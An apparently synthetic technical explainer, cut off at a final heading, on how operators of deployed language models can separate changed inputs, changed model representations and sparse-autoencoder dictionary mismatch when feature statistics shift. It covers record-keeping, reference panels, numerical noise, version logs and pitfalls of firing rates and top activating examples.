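# How to tell changed inputs from changed representations when monitoring a model's interpretable features

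## What can change when a feature's statistics change

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few units, called features, chosen from thousands or millions. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in computer code. An operator who runs an SAE alongside a deployed model can count how often each feature fires and collect the text on which it fires. The same change in a feature's count can have any of three causes. People may have started to send different text, an update may have changed how the model represents the same text, or the SAE may no longer describe the model's activity well.

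### From text to features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, which researchers call the activation or hidden state. The activation depends only on that token and the tokens before it. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), a study of topic monitoring, explains that this holds both while the model reads a prompt and while it writes, because each token it writes joins the context for the next one.

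A single number in the list seldom means much on its own. The hypothesis behind SAEs, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), is that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more directions than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Write $h$ for the activation at one token. In the common ReLU design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an encoder computes the feature values $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

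$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $h$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one feature's weights for summing the entries of the result. The encoder adds an offset to each sum, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature is active when its value $z_j$ is above zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of all active features, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most feature values to zero.

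The second term has a side effect: it also shrinks the values of features that ought to be strong. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and limit the number of active features directly:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder is unchanged. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) points out that TopK couples the features, so whether one fires depends on how strong the others are. This is a drawback for monitoring because a feature can drop out of the top 64 when the text touches on many other things, even if its own score hasn't changed. That study replaced TopK after training with JumpReLU, which keeps any score above a threshold and treats each feature independently.

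No SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, and no feature fires for a concept represented only in that error.

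Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name a feature, researchers search a large body of text for the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what those passages share. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 passages for each feature. For feature 31164353 of their largest SAE, these passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that automated pipelines now name features at scale.

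A name of this kind describes a feature's strong activations. When Templeton and colleagues had another model rate about 1,000 activations per feature against the proposed name, the strong activations fitted the name well and the weak ones less well. For example, the bridge feature also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when the named concept is present. So even before anything changes, a feature's firing rate is an imperfect measure of how common the concept is.

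### What the statistics depend on

The firing rate is the share of tokens, or of conversations, on which a feature is active. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, computes it over $N$ tokens as $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[z_j(t) > 0]$. A conversation counts if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens, so the conversation rate is higher than the token rate and rises with conversation length. Top activating examples are the passages in a sample that activate the feature most strongly. They depend on the sample's size as well as its content, since a larger sample contains more extreme cases.

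In an invented example, a company runs an assistant for the general public, and its SAE has a feature the operators named "questions about medicine doses". The feature fires in 2.0% of conversations before a model update and in 5.0% three months later.

Both figures are values of the same function:

$$r_j(P, M, D) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[\,z_j(x; M, D) > 0 \text{ at some token}\,\big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of inputs, including the system prompt the company puts before each conversation. $M$ is the model version, meaning the weights, the serving software and the numerical settings. $D$ is the dictionary, the full set of features with their encoder and decoder weights. A feature's top activating examples also depend on $P$, $M$ and $D$.

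A change in $P$ is a data distribution shift. The kind that matters most here is input-side concept change, in which a concept becomes more or less common or appears in new forms or contexts. For example, a pharmacy chain may have put a link to the assistant on its website. A representation change is a change in $M$ that makes the same input produce different activations. After the update, the model might represent any quantity with a unit much as it used to represent a dose, and the feature would then fire on recipes.

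The dictionary's weights stay the same until somebody retrains or replaces it, but its accuracy can change. Dictionary mismatch is the loss of accuracy when an SAE is applied to activations unlike those it was trained on. New inputs or a new model version can cause it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, analyzes the case of a new model version. It derives, for a simplified linear autoencoder, that a frozen dictionary reconstructs the model's representations less accurately after they change, and that adapting the dictionary can remove the added error.

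More than one of these can contribute to the rise from 2.0% to 5.0%. Running both model versions on both sets of conversations shows how much of the rise comes from the inputs and how much from the update.

### Why an unchanged model narrows the causes

If the weights, serving software and numerical settings stay the same, the model is a fixed function. A given context always produces the same activations, and an unchanged dictionary turns them into the same feature values. The feature's firing rate can then change only because different contexts arrive or because the operator measures differently, for example by sampling other conversations or lowering a threshold. It cannot change because the model now represents medicine questions differently. Unfamiliar text may still produce activations that the dictionary represents inaccurately. In that case, the shift in activations comes from the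 inputs, and the misreading is a measurement error.

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same input because computers round. The order in which a graphics processor adds up numbers depends on how many requests it handles together, and a different order can give a slightly different sum. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying what a provider runs, credits earlier work with software routines that remove this effect when the model, implementation and device all stay the same. Many deployments use mixed hardware and ordinary routines, so they can still show these small differences.

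*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much this matters by running three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters at several batch sizes and numerical precisions, then comparing the verdicts of probes, which are small classifiers that read activations. On the last token of an identical prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. The noise had no systematic direction, so it should not add up to a trend. Khatri tested probes rather than SAE features, and a feature whose score lies close to its threshold may be more easily disturbed. Still, noise present in both periods is a poor explanation for a rate that more than doubles.

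Rounding differences can have a larger effect when the model generates text, because they can change the tokens and therefore the activations that follow. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size led two runs to different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth generated token. Where the tokens had diverged, 12.9% of probe verdicts changed, compared with 0.12–0.15% where they matched. This fits the fixed-model argument, since the later tokens had different contexts. A comparison "on the same input" therefore has to use identical text, including the model's replies.

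The argument applies to whole contexts, but people easily misapply it to words. The word "dose" produces different activations in questions about paracetamol and questions about radiation, so if radiation questions become common, the features that fire on "dose" will shift. The representation has not changed in the sense used here, because the model still maps each context to the same activation.

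Such effects of context are large and regular. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took 1,000 prompts and either added an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper around the request or made small edits to its words and punctuation. They measured the features at a matching token in a part of the request that they had left intact. In all 27 SAEs, across eight unchanged language models, added context and wrappers produced stronger recurring feature changes than the local edits. A company that rewrites its system prompt or adds a template around user messages can therefore expect features to change the same day, even if the model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) found that unfamiliar or corrupted images also activated different sets of features in image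 classifiers with frozen weights, and that these sets were distinct enough to flag those images.

### What does alter the mapping

Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) is the obvious case. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning with one fixed SAE. The overlap between the active features and the original set (shared features divided by all features in either set) fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716, while the fraction of variance unexplained rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. A stable reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the features have stayed the same, although this SAE missed more than half of the variance from the start. The largest change in any feature also grew with depth, from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, so how much of an update an operator sees depends on the layer where they attach the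 SAE.

Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while keeping the original weights fixed, also change the mapping. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, write the activation as a function of the input, the token position and all current weights, adapter included. They use a frozen SAE as a "fixed coordinate system" and record the average size of the change in each feature's value on the same inputs.

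Compression is easier to overlook, because operators compress a model to save memory and hope that nothing else changes. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to fewer bits, and used the same SAE to compare each feature's values on identical tokens before and after. A feature "survived" if the two series had a correlation above 0.9. 99.1% of active features survived with 8-bit weights, but only 51.3% survived with 6-bit weights. At 7 bits, the model's perplexity, the usual measure of how well it predicts text, improved by 5.65%, while 18.7% of its active features had degraded. The 7-bit model would therefore have passed standard quality checks. Duan used the simplest rounding method available, and more careful ones may do less harm.

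The way a model is served can change without anyone intending an update. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of several Claude models in August and early September of that year. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. A bug like the second can change the model's replies, and therefore the text it processes next, without changing the activations on the user's prompt. Anthropic investigated responses, not activations, so it is unknown how much any feature's statistics would have changed. But an operator who assumed that the model version stayed the same throughout those weeks would have been wrong for part of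 the traffic.

In the invented case, the update came between the two measurements, so the fixed-model argument doesn't apply to the whole rise. It does apply to the three months after the update, provided that nothing else in $M$ changed. If the rate was 2.1% in the first week on the new version and rose from there, the later rise came from the inputs or the measurement. A jump in the first week would be harder to interpret, because an update can also change what the assistant writes and what people ask it.

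### Covariate shift, concept drift and feature drift

Machine learning's older terms for changing data only partly fit this subject. They usually describe a system that predicts a label $Y$ from an input $X$. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) repeats a widely used set of definitions from 2012. They apply to medicine questions as follows, with $Y$ as the correct answer to "does this text ask about a dose?"

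| Term | What changes | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same | The mix of text changes, but each text keeps its correct label |
| Prior probability shift | $P(Y)$, while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same | Dose questions become more common, in the same wording as before |
| Concept shift | The relation between $X$ and $Y$ | An existing word becomes the name of a drug, so old text acquires a new correct label |

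The meaning of "concept drift" is less settled. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) records a usage in which it means a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, also called real drift, while a change in $P(X)$ is called virtual drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. Representation change fits neither definition, because $Y$ is a fact about the world, whereas the activation $h$ is a product of the model. The two are easy to confuse because a representation change is a change in $P(h \mid X)$, which has the same form as concept shift with $h$ in place of $Y$. If the model is unchanged, $P(h \mid X)$ stays constant apart from rounding, so only $P(X)$ can change.

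"Feature drift" is more ambiguous, because "feature" has several meanings. In *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020), features are input variables, the columns of a data stream. *Drift to Remember* (2024) uses the word for a network's whole internal representation of a fixed input and tracks how it changes as the weights change. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses it for the directions in an SAE's decoder and measures the angle between them at different training checkpoints. Ning and colleagues use "drift" to mean a change in a feature's value on the same inputs. Drift in this last sense and a change in the feature's firing rate on live traffic can each happen without the other.

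## Keeping the records that later comparisons need

By the time anyone wants to run the old and new model versions on the same text, the provider has often retired the old model or the conversations have been deleted. The table lists what to save before anything changes.

| Record | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|
| Reference panel: a fixed set of inputs to run again through every model version | Does the new version represent identical text differently? |
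| Dated random sample of live inputs, with exact tokens and system prompts | Did people start to send different text, and what was it? |
| Runnable copy of the old model version | What would the old version have done with today's inputs? |
| The dictionary, with its normalisation constants and thresholds | Do the two measurements use the same feature? |
| Log of releases and serving changes | What else changed on the day the statistics moved? |
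| Version of the language model that writes the feature labels | Did the feature change, or only its description? |

### Building a reference panel

Each item in the panel should be a whole context stored as tokens (the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's original replies), so that every version processes the same text.

A random sample of traffic is a poor panel for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the probability that $n$ random conversations contain no example of it is $(1-p)^n$. For a concept found in one conversation in 10,000, a random panel of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example. The operator therefore has to collect rare cases deliberately and report them separately from the random sample.

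It is safer to choose the panel's texts by concept, using keywords or human judgement, than by whether the feature fired on them. Suppose the company with the medicine-dose feature fills its panel with conversations in which that feature fired. The rate on those texts starts at 100% and can only fall, so any disturbance will look like a loss. It is also safer to add near misses, such as recipes and doses for pets, because they would reveal whether the feature has begun to fire on any quantity with a unit.

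The panel can be smaller than a live sample because both versions process the same texts. If, among $n$ texts, the feature appears on $c$ where it was absent before and disappears from $b$, the rate changes by $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$. For example, if the feature fires on half of 1,000 dose questions and the update adds 60 and removes 20, the rate rises by 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 0.9. Two separate samples of 1,000 would give a standard error of 2.2 points, too large to establish the same rise. With fewer than a hundred texts, even paired results are imprecise. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 8.6 to 29.0 points for the drop in how often a small model recommended urgent care on 93 prompts after fine-tuning.

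Panels also go out of date, since one assembled in 2025 has no questions about a drug launched in 2026. Replacing old items breaks the series of comparable results, so it is better to add a dated set of items each year and keep the earlier sets. Each new set needs a baseline from the old model, which is one reason to keep that model runnable.

Leakage is harder to notice. If panel texts enter the training data, the new version may learn those particular texts and represent them differently, so changes on the panel will not reflect changes on other texts. Texts from published benchmarks may already be in the training data. An operator who fine-tunes on logged conversations should exclude the panel and its near-duplicates from training, and can reserve half the panel for major updates. A much larger change on the half in regular use than on the reserved half would suggest leakage.

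### Live inputs: text, activations or counts

The live sample should be random and dated, and it should be stored with the rule used to select it, since a change in that rule can look like a change in traffic. With 10,000 conversations, a 2.0% firing rate has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

"Exact tokens" means everything the model read, including parts that no user sees. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the context on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. A log of the visible conversation would not have recorded the deletion.

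Many operators would rather store feature counts than text, for privacy and to save space. With daily counts alone, the company in the invented case could show when its feature rose from 2.0% to 5.0%, but it could not read the conversations behind the rise, run them through another model version or measure them again with a new dictionary. Counts stored per user are also less anonymous than they look, because a record that "questions about medicine doses" fired for a named customer is health information.

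Storing the activations themselves is a compromise. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, a million tokens take about 8 gigabytes per layer. A new dictionary can process the stored activations later, but a new model needs the text. Storing activations doesn't solve the privacy problem either, and they should have the same protection as text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites work that recovered prompts from a model's log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

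A workable compromise is to keep the text until after an update, run both versions of the model on it, and then delete it and keep the totals. The only text kept permanently is the panel, which is built from consenting users or written for the purpose. The operator should also decide in advance who may read the sample. When Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

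### A copy of the old model that still runs

Ciaperoni and colleagues give a general reason to keep the earlier model. They argue that explaining a change in behaviour requires comparing the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after it. Analysing only the new checkpoint can show what drives its answers, but not whether that was already present in the earlier one. They call this problem "explanatory underdetermination", and it applies to any method that uses only one checkpoint.

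Their main demonstration uses a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. For one prompt, a standard method of scoring how much each input word contributes picked out "headache" in the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the original model's scores showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most. They then trained an SAE on activations from both versions and listed the 20 features that had changed most. Eight had become weaker, including one for confusion and mood symptoms and one for burns and toxic exposures. None of the eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so ranking features in that model alone would have missed them.

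Ciaperoni and colleagues also copied the old model's activations into the third-to-last layer of the new model while it generated text. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points, which is evidence that the layer plays a causal role. As a control, they trained a "placebo" model in the same way on correct advice, and its urgent-care rate did not change significantly. Both experiments require the old checkpoint, which provides the activations to copy and the starting point for training the placebo.

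These analyses do not all need the same records. Copying activations during generation requires a running model. The list of weakened features could have been made from saved feature values alone, provided they came from the old version on the same prompts and the dictionary already existed. Answering questions that nobody thought of at the time, including any about later inputs, requires a running copy of the old version.

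Operators who rent a model may have little time to make such comparisons. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used 15 models between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and later re-queried them. By 17 August, ten were gone. With open weights, a user with enough computing power can run a known version that is fixed by definition, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out. The archive should also hold the tokenizer, the template that formats conversations, the serving software and the numerical settings. A restore test soon after archiving will show whether anything is missing, because the restored copy has to reproduce its saved panel activations.

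### The dictionary and its labels

The decoder and encoder weights do not fully determine when a feature fires. Many SAEs expect activations divided by a constant $c$, and some apply a threshold $\theta_j$ to each feature, so that feature $j$ fires when

$$w_j \cdot \left(\frac{h}{c} - b_{\text{pre}}\right) + b_{\text{enc},j} > \theta_j$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's row of encoder weights. If a maintenance script recomputes $c$ from this month's traffic, many features will shift at once, although the model and the weights of the SAE are the same as before. The layer, the exact point within it where the SAE reads, and the value of $k$ in a TopK design belong in the same file.

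Feature labels need a version too, because a language model usually writes them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays. It examined five updates and could not show for any of them that the agreement score stayed within the range set in advance as equivalent. The score fell by 0.09 to 0.13 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 0.12 to 0.17 with an update of another model, Nova. Grading essays is different from naming features, but a label-writing model could plausibly shift in the same way. If a feature's label changes from "medicine doses" to "quantities with units" after a labelling run, the operator should give the new labeller the old examples before concluding that the feature has changed.

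### How far numerical noise moves activations

On most hardware, a rerun of the panel never matches the first run exactly, so the operator needs to know how large a difference to ignore. Khatri, whose probe results appeared above, also measured the activations. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the activation at the last prompt token by a median of 0.5% to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. In float16, which has three more bits of precision, the shift was about eight times smaller. In float32, for two of the three models, at least 99.9% of activations were identical to the last bit. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar gap in outputs, with the probability of the top token varying 4.6 to 11 times as much in bfloat16 as in float16.

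The noise hardly grew with depth and left the overall geometry of the activations intact, but it reordered close neighbours. In bfloat16, about 5% of each text's ten nearest neighbours changed. Lists of top activating examples may be similarly unstable when several passages have almost equal values.

Khatri used batches of 4 to 16, which are small for a production server. Operators should therefore measure their own noise by running the panel several times on an unchanged version, at different batch sizes and on each type of hardware. A float32 run makes a good archival baseline because it is almost perfectly repeatable, but it doesn't exactly reproduce what users received. A precision setting can also fail outright, as when Gemma-3-4B in float16 produced numbers too large for the format and every activation Khatri recorded from the middle layer onward was invalid.

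### The version log

The log should record each change to the weights, serving software, numerical precision, hardware, routing, system prompt and default settings, including when it started and what share of traffic it reached. Each stored conversation should also include the identifiers of the configuration that served it. A release calendar is too coarse, as the Claude incidents of 2025 showed. Routing during those incidents was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again, and about 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misrouted message. A feature common among the affected users could have shifted while the overall average barely moved.

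Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs produced different symptoms on each. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not at first connect them with a routine load-balancing change made that day. A workaround from December 2024 had also hidden one of the bugs until engineers removed the workaround in August. A log that omitted routine changes would have left out the most useful entries.

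The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 came from the product layer, and the serving layer beneath it was unaffected. Besides the reasoning bug, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and added a line to the system prompt on 16 April to limit the length of answers. The prompt change had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one test. All three changes could shift feature statistics even though the weights stayed the same.

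Recording a model's name does not replace these entries, because the model behind a name can change. In May 2025, Google announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the version dated 03-25 "now points to the most recent version (05-06)", so developers who kept requesting the March model received the May one. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer posted a response whose version field showed the new name. That field is therefore worth storing with every request. Another developer reported that the team behind the Aider coding benchmark had found an error in its published cost figures for the March model and could no longer rerun that model.

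The website and the API (the interface for programmers) can also give different results under the same model name. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Its scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025 and from 70 to 75 two weeks later, with no documented change of version. The average score through the API stayed at 24.8. A social media post pointed to new system prompts, but xAI, Grok's developer, published no account of the change.

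*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators who build on someone else's model use automatic checks to block an update until it meets preset standards. This works where the provider lets customers choose when to switch, but a change made without notice reaches users before any check can run.

### What an outsider can establish

Someone with API access can often detect that something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these fluctuate, they average repeated samples from two periods and test whether the averages differ by more than they would if the samples were regrouped at random. In trials on altered open models, the test could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning, though changes made through small adapters were harder to detect. Hourly checks cost about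 $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices.

They followed 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with open weights, so a host may change how it serves a model even when the weights are published. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The counts are uncertain because no provider confirmed any of the changes. Two of those contacted declined to give details, and two did not answer. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned them.

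The test cannot identify the cause of a change, because new weights, a new system prompt and a different set of graphics processors can all move the log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes its test as checking whether the model's parameters changed, yet lists system-prompt changes among the modifications a deployed model may undergo. Documentation may not identify the cause either. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one that users reach.

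An outsider can directly compare two endpoints that are available at the same time. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, developers fixed the random seed, set the temperature to zero and compared the text, log probabilities and token counts from Google's endpoints. They concluded that Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, still served the March model. Longer records of outputs can show how much performance varies. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models on a materials-science task for 18 months and found variations of up to 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5.

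None of these records capture the model's features, because an ordinary API does not return activations. An outsider can run the prompts and replies through an open model with its own SAE and track that model's features instead. If the open model is kept fixed, its features can reveal changes in the text, but not whether the hosted model now represents the same text differently.

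## Choosing the features to watch and measuring them

After storing the panel, the live sample and the dictionary, the operator must choose which features to follow and which statistics to compute. The company in the invented example follows one feature, labelled "questions about medicine doses". This is the simplest choice, but a single feature seldom covers a whole concept.

### One feature, a family or the whole dictionary

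*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested SAEs on concepts the researchers had specified in advance and found signs of widespread feature splitting, in which many features share one concept. Absorption is harder to spot. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a broad feature failing to fire on part of a narrower concept that it should include. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that does not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature does. Training encourages this because it favors using few features at a time. If the company's dictionary also has a feature for insulin doses, the general dose feature may not fire on insulin questions, and a surge of them would not raise the general feature's firing rate.

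A family is a group of features that tend to fire together or that represent closely related concepts. The operator can count the conversations in which any member fires, which is less vulnerable to splitting and absorption than a single feature's count. To assemble the family, the operator can run the panel's dose questions and near misses through the model and keep the features that fire on many of the dose questions and few of the near misses. Recording each member's own rate is also useful, because the total can hide a shift from one member to another.

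Monitoring the whole dictionary is the only way to detect a change that nobody thought to look for, but it produces many false alarms and includes many features that fire too rarely or too often to be informative. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding text that activates chosen features, discarded features with a firing rate above 2% or below 0.001%. At the lower limit, a feature fires about ten times per million tokens, which is too rare to track from week to week.

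Evidence on whether a larger dictionary helps is mixed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The two largest sizes were best at recovering both broad and narrow concepts in hierarchies such as places and species. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. Tian and colleagues studied a language model with dictionaries of up to a million features and found that features in larger dictionaries fired less reliably on text resembling their own examples. The two studies used different models and measures, so the operator has to check the dictionary in use.

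### What each statistic records

| Statistic | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate per token | Share of tokens on which the feature is active | Whether many conversations or a few long ones supply those tokens |
| Firing rate per conversation | Share of conversations with at least one active token | How often the feature fires within each conversation |
| Mean strength when active | Average of the feature's values above zero | All the text on which the feature is silent |
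| Activation distribution | Share of tokens at each level of strength, including zero | Which text produced the values |
| Co-firing | How much more often two features share a conversation than chance would give | Why they occur together |
| Top activating examples | The passages with the highest values in a sample | Everything outside the extreme tail |

The share of conversations in which a feature fires can rise even if the share of tokens on which it fires stays the same. Suppose the dose feature fired independently on 0.01% of tokens. It would appear in 2.0% of conversations of 200 tokens and in 4.9% of conversations of 500 tokens, so longer conversations alone could account for almost all of the rise in the invented case. The effect would be smaller in practice because real activations cluster, as doses come up repeatedly in a conversation about them. It is still worth comparing conversations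 of similar length before looking for another cause.

A feature's mean strength can fall even though no text activates it less than before. Say the company samples 10,000 conversations in each period and records the feature's highest value in each. In the first period, 200 conversations activate the feature, with a mean of 10. In the second, 200 conversations of the same kind still average 10, but 300 of a new kind average 4, so the overall mean drops to 6.4. The full distribution would show the new group of weak activations, but it would not reveal a switch from questions about paracetamol to questions about ibuprofen that activate the feature equally strongly.

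A convenient measure of co-firing is the ratio $r_{jk}/(r_j r_k)$, where $r_{jk}$ is the share of conversations in which features $j$ and $k$ are both active. If the dose feature fires in 5% of conversations and a recipe feature in 4%, they would fire together in 0.2% by chance. An observed 1.5% gives a ratio of 7.5, so the operator should read conversations about food. People may be asking how to hide a tablet in a cat's dinner, or the dose feature may be responding to grams of flour. A dictionary of 34 million features has about 580 trillion pairs, which is too many to compute the ratio for each, so operators have to restrict it to the features they watch.

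Co-firing also depends on wording. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which features were active on a noun and then put compatible adjectives in front of it, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features stopped firing, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar across several SAE designs and models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Two features may therefore stop firing together because users have started to write longer descriptions.

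### Why top activating examples mislead over time

A list of top examples is the quickest way to see what a feature responds to, but also the easiest to misread when comparing two periods. Suppose one in 500 of the dose feature's activations comes from a veterinary dosing table, and these tables activate it more strongly than anything else. A sample of 10,000 conversations with 200 activations has a 67% chance of containing no such table, so the top 20 examples will probably be ordinary questions. A sample of a million conversations will contain about 40 tables, enough to fill the top 20. The feature then appears to have changed from human to animal medicine, although only the sample size differs.

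Even samples of equal size can mislead if they come from different sources. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reported this problem before SAEs were in common use, in single neurons of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the unmodified model. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Any one of these sets of sentences would have suggested a clear but wrong name for the neuron.

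The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Both annotators also saw a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions in the activation space, about the same as the 80% for neurons, but in only 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each collection occupied its own region of the activation space, so the extreme points in any direction were different kinds of text. Second, sentences close together in that space tended to be about the same thing, so the sentences at the end of even an arbitrary direction formed a coherent cluster. Third, people sometimes see patterns that are not there. Some directions were related to the same words in all four collections, so not all of them are meaningless.

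Traffic from January and June can differ in the same way as text from Quora and Wikipedia. The top examples can therefore change completely even if the model and the dictionary have not changed.

Conclusions about SAE features remain unstable when drawn from a small set of examples, even though SAEs were supposed to provide cleaner units than neurons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated an automated labelling procedure with different random draws from the same text. In one step, a second language model tests how well each description predicts its feature's activity. On three of the four scores they tried, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The descriptions stayed similar in wording, so an operator who compares only labels would not notice the change in rankings.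 These results concern only the scores, and a feature can respond consistently to text while its score fluctuates.

An operator who selects features by such a score should therefore compute it on several draws. Van der Ben and colleagues propose two minimum standards. At least half of the variation in scores should come from lasting differences between features, and the overlap between the best features in two draws should be at least twice what chance would produce. "Detection", which tests whether a description separates text that activates the feature from text that does not, was the most stable of the four scores overall, but it still fell well short of the first standard when the draw changed.

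The remedy for the examples is to sample them from the whole range of activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten top examples and adds five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. It tests the resulting description on separate articles and includes text that doesn't activate the feature. Some of that text activates another feature with a similar direction, which makes the test harder.

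The operator has to keep the boundaries between the quarters where they were in the first period. If the operator recalculates them each month, each quarter will hold 25% of the activations, and a growing number of weak activations will go unnoticed. The table continues the invented case, using the highest activation in each conversation. It assumes that readers find the same share of dose questions at each activation strength in both periods.

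| Strength | Share really about doses | Share of activations before | Share of activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Second quarter | 70% | 25% | 20% |
| Third quarter | 90% | 25% | 15% |
| Strongest quarter | 100% | 25% | 10% |

After weighting each row by its share of activations, 75% of the flagged conversations were about doses before and roughly 60% were afterwards. The feature's rate rose from 2.0% to 5.0%, but the rate of flagged conversations about doses rose only from 1.5% to 3.0%. The top examples would all have been about doses in both periods.

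### When a feature falls silent

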